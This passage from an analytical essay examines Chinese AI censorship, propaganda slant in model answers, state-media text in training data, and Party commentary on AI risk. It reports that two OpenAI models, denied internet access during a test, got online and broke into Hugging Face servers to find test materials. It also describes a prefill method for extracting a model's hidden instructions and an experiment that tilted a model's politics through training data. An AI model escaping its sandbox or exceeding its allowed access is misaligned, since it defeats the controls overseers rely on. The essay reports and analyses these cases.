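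So the strong form of Zhang's prediction failed. But Zhang was talking about the draft, and its harshest parts never took effect, so the record since then can't show what would have happened to a company that had to guarantee the truth of every answer.

A small gap also doesn't show that the controls have done no harm, because we can't observe how good Chinese models would be without them. State support could be hiding considerable harm. Colville and colleagues list a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), several provincial funds, and cities that offer start-ups cheap computing power. American limits on exports to China complicate the comparison further, because they may slow Chinese companies independently of censorship.

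An index of general ability is a poor measure of the harm censorship does. A model can write excellent software and still be useless to someone studying the Sichuan earthquake of 2008. When Colville and colleagues asked DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, how many children died in badly built schools there, it gave no figure and described the government's response as "swift". A coding score doesn't measure that loss to the person asking. The rankings also omit any start-ups that gave up at the prospect of a CAC filing.

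The exemption for research, the subsidies and the softened rules all let engineers improve a model's abilities with little political interference, while the CAC concentrates on the answers the public gets from the finished product. If the system works this way, strong models and strict control can coexist for a long time. The second half of Zhang's prediction is then probably more interesting to argue about than the gap itself.

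### Guidance in the answers

*Guided Intelligence* largely tests that second half. It argues that foreigners usually look for the wrong thing in Chinese models. They ask about the Tiananmen massacre, see a refusal, and conclude that the problem is censorship, which a developer can remove. Information guidance is harder to spot because the model does answer, but with a slant in what it includes and how it phrases the answer. The paper calls blunt guidance, recognisable by its official slogans, "hard propaganda", and guidance woven into an otherwise normal answer "soft propaganda".

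They tested models from ten companies, including foreign models built on Chinese ones, in several languages. They questioned most of the models directly rather than through the company's own website, which adds another layer of filtering. They opened a new chat for each question and asked it three times if they doubted the first answer. None of the ten companies' models was completely free of guidance.

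Qwen2.5, an older model from Alibaba, would discuss Tiananmen in several languages. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, as Zhang's "more and more" would suggest, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Guidance is evidently not confined to Chinese, since Qwen3 aggressively defended the government's record in Xinjiang in English. When asked in Thai or Hindi, however, it cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

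China's official line can also persist in models that foreign companies build on Chinese ones. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with help from a Japanese government grant. Asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model once replied that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support China's official position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country". When the testers typed "it's" instead of "its", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

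This qualitative study has limits. "Completely free" is a demanding standard because a single slanted answer fails it. The study doesn't include a matched set of American models answering the same political questions, so readers can't tell how much of the slant is peculiar to Chinese ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, before Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a state body that works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the research, though the authors take responsibility for the conclusions. The agency's mission is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the transcripts false.

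One technique seems weak. To uncover Qwen3's hidden instructions, the researchers wrote the beginning of its reasoning themselves. Their text had the model recall its training on what to say about China, then broke off at the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 filled in the list with rules about staying positive and avoiding criticism, which the researchers take as evidence of what its developers taught it. But language models are made to continue text plausibly, so Qwen3 may have invented rules to suit the opening. Its finished answers are better evidence than this list.

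The study also can't show how each slant arose. Alibaba may have trained it into the model to satisfy the CAC, or the model may have learned some of it from text on the Chinese internet, which would affect American models as well.

### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed that route through six studies. They started with about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts and almost 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

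Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ran from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer couldn't remove them just by blocking official sites such as the People's Daily.

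Companies like OpenAI don't disclose their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive twenty-word phrases from state media and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had very probably seen the material in training.

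A third study tested whether such material changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta with little Chinese in its training data, and trained copies of it on different texts: government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and general Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no, using the phrase "people's democracy".

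This is the strongest part of the evidence on cause, because the researchers controlled the training text. But the model was small and old, and adding text at the end of training may work differently from mixing it in at the start. The next two studies therefore tested commercial products. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free ChatGPT, gave substantially more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The same was true of questions that real users had asked.

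Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Models portrayed governments more favourably in the languages of countries with tighter control of the media. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers say that no single study settles the matter. They repeated three of the six studies, including the language comparison and the cross-country one, on the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

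The fear in 2023 was that American chatbots would bring Western values to Chinese users. These findings rule out the simplest version of that fear, that a chatbot carries its maker's politics to every reader. The Chinese-speaking users whom officials most wanted to protect were getting the answers most influenced by China's own state media. This also helps explain why ChatGPT did worse in Chinese on NewsGuard's test. But the findings don't show that the fear was baseless, because an answer can be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English and still include statements about Xinjiang that no Chinese newspaper would print.

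The Huaqiao scholars had no example of a country planting material for models to learn from. Waight and colleagues have documented something close to one in China, though they think the influence so far has been indirect and unintended. The Party wrote those articles to guide newspaper readers, years before anyone used them to train a chatbot.

This supports Bandurski's argument in a way his essay didn't foresee. Huang Chuxin proposed Party-controlled data, and to some extent Party-controlled media had already produced it, without a plan and well beyond China's borders. This may become deliberate. Lingua Sinica (2026) reported that the CAC co-organised a forum in Henan in March 2026 on using AI to produce and spread "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting news. If much of that output ends up on the open web, later models may learn from it too.

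### Models that escape

Everything so far concerns what chatbots tell people, but *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) is about what AI models do. The commentary, published in July 2026 on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, discussed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a security test. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits but denied them direct internet access. The models got online anyway and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test materials.

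Zhong concluded from the incident that an AI's actions may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because it can combine hundreds of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. A bank of test questions about separatism does not address that risk. The commentary also served a political purpose by blaming America's market-led approach for the escape.

The print journal went further on 16 November. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website republished the passage eleven days later.

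*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It adds that some readers may take the language as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Official statements of this kind warrant some suspicion. Colville and colleagues think the CAC mentioned "catastrophic risks" in a 2025 framework mainly to win trust abroad, and they noticed that the English text left out the Chinese text's reference to "ideological security". Winning trust abroad is a less convincing explanation for an essay in Chinese in the Party's own theory journal.

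The essay is still partly ideological. Qing Yuan criticises countries that impose a single standard of values on others, and wants "the common values of all humanity", a favourite phrase of Xi's, to shape AI's values. But the worry about survival is separate, since a model could recite the core socialist values perfectly and still escape human control. Qing Yuan calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but doesn't propose slowing development, and in the same passage asks governments to leave industry room to experiment.
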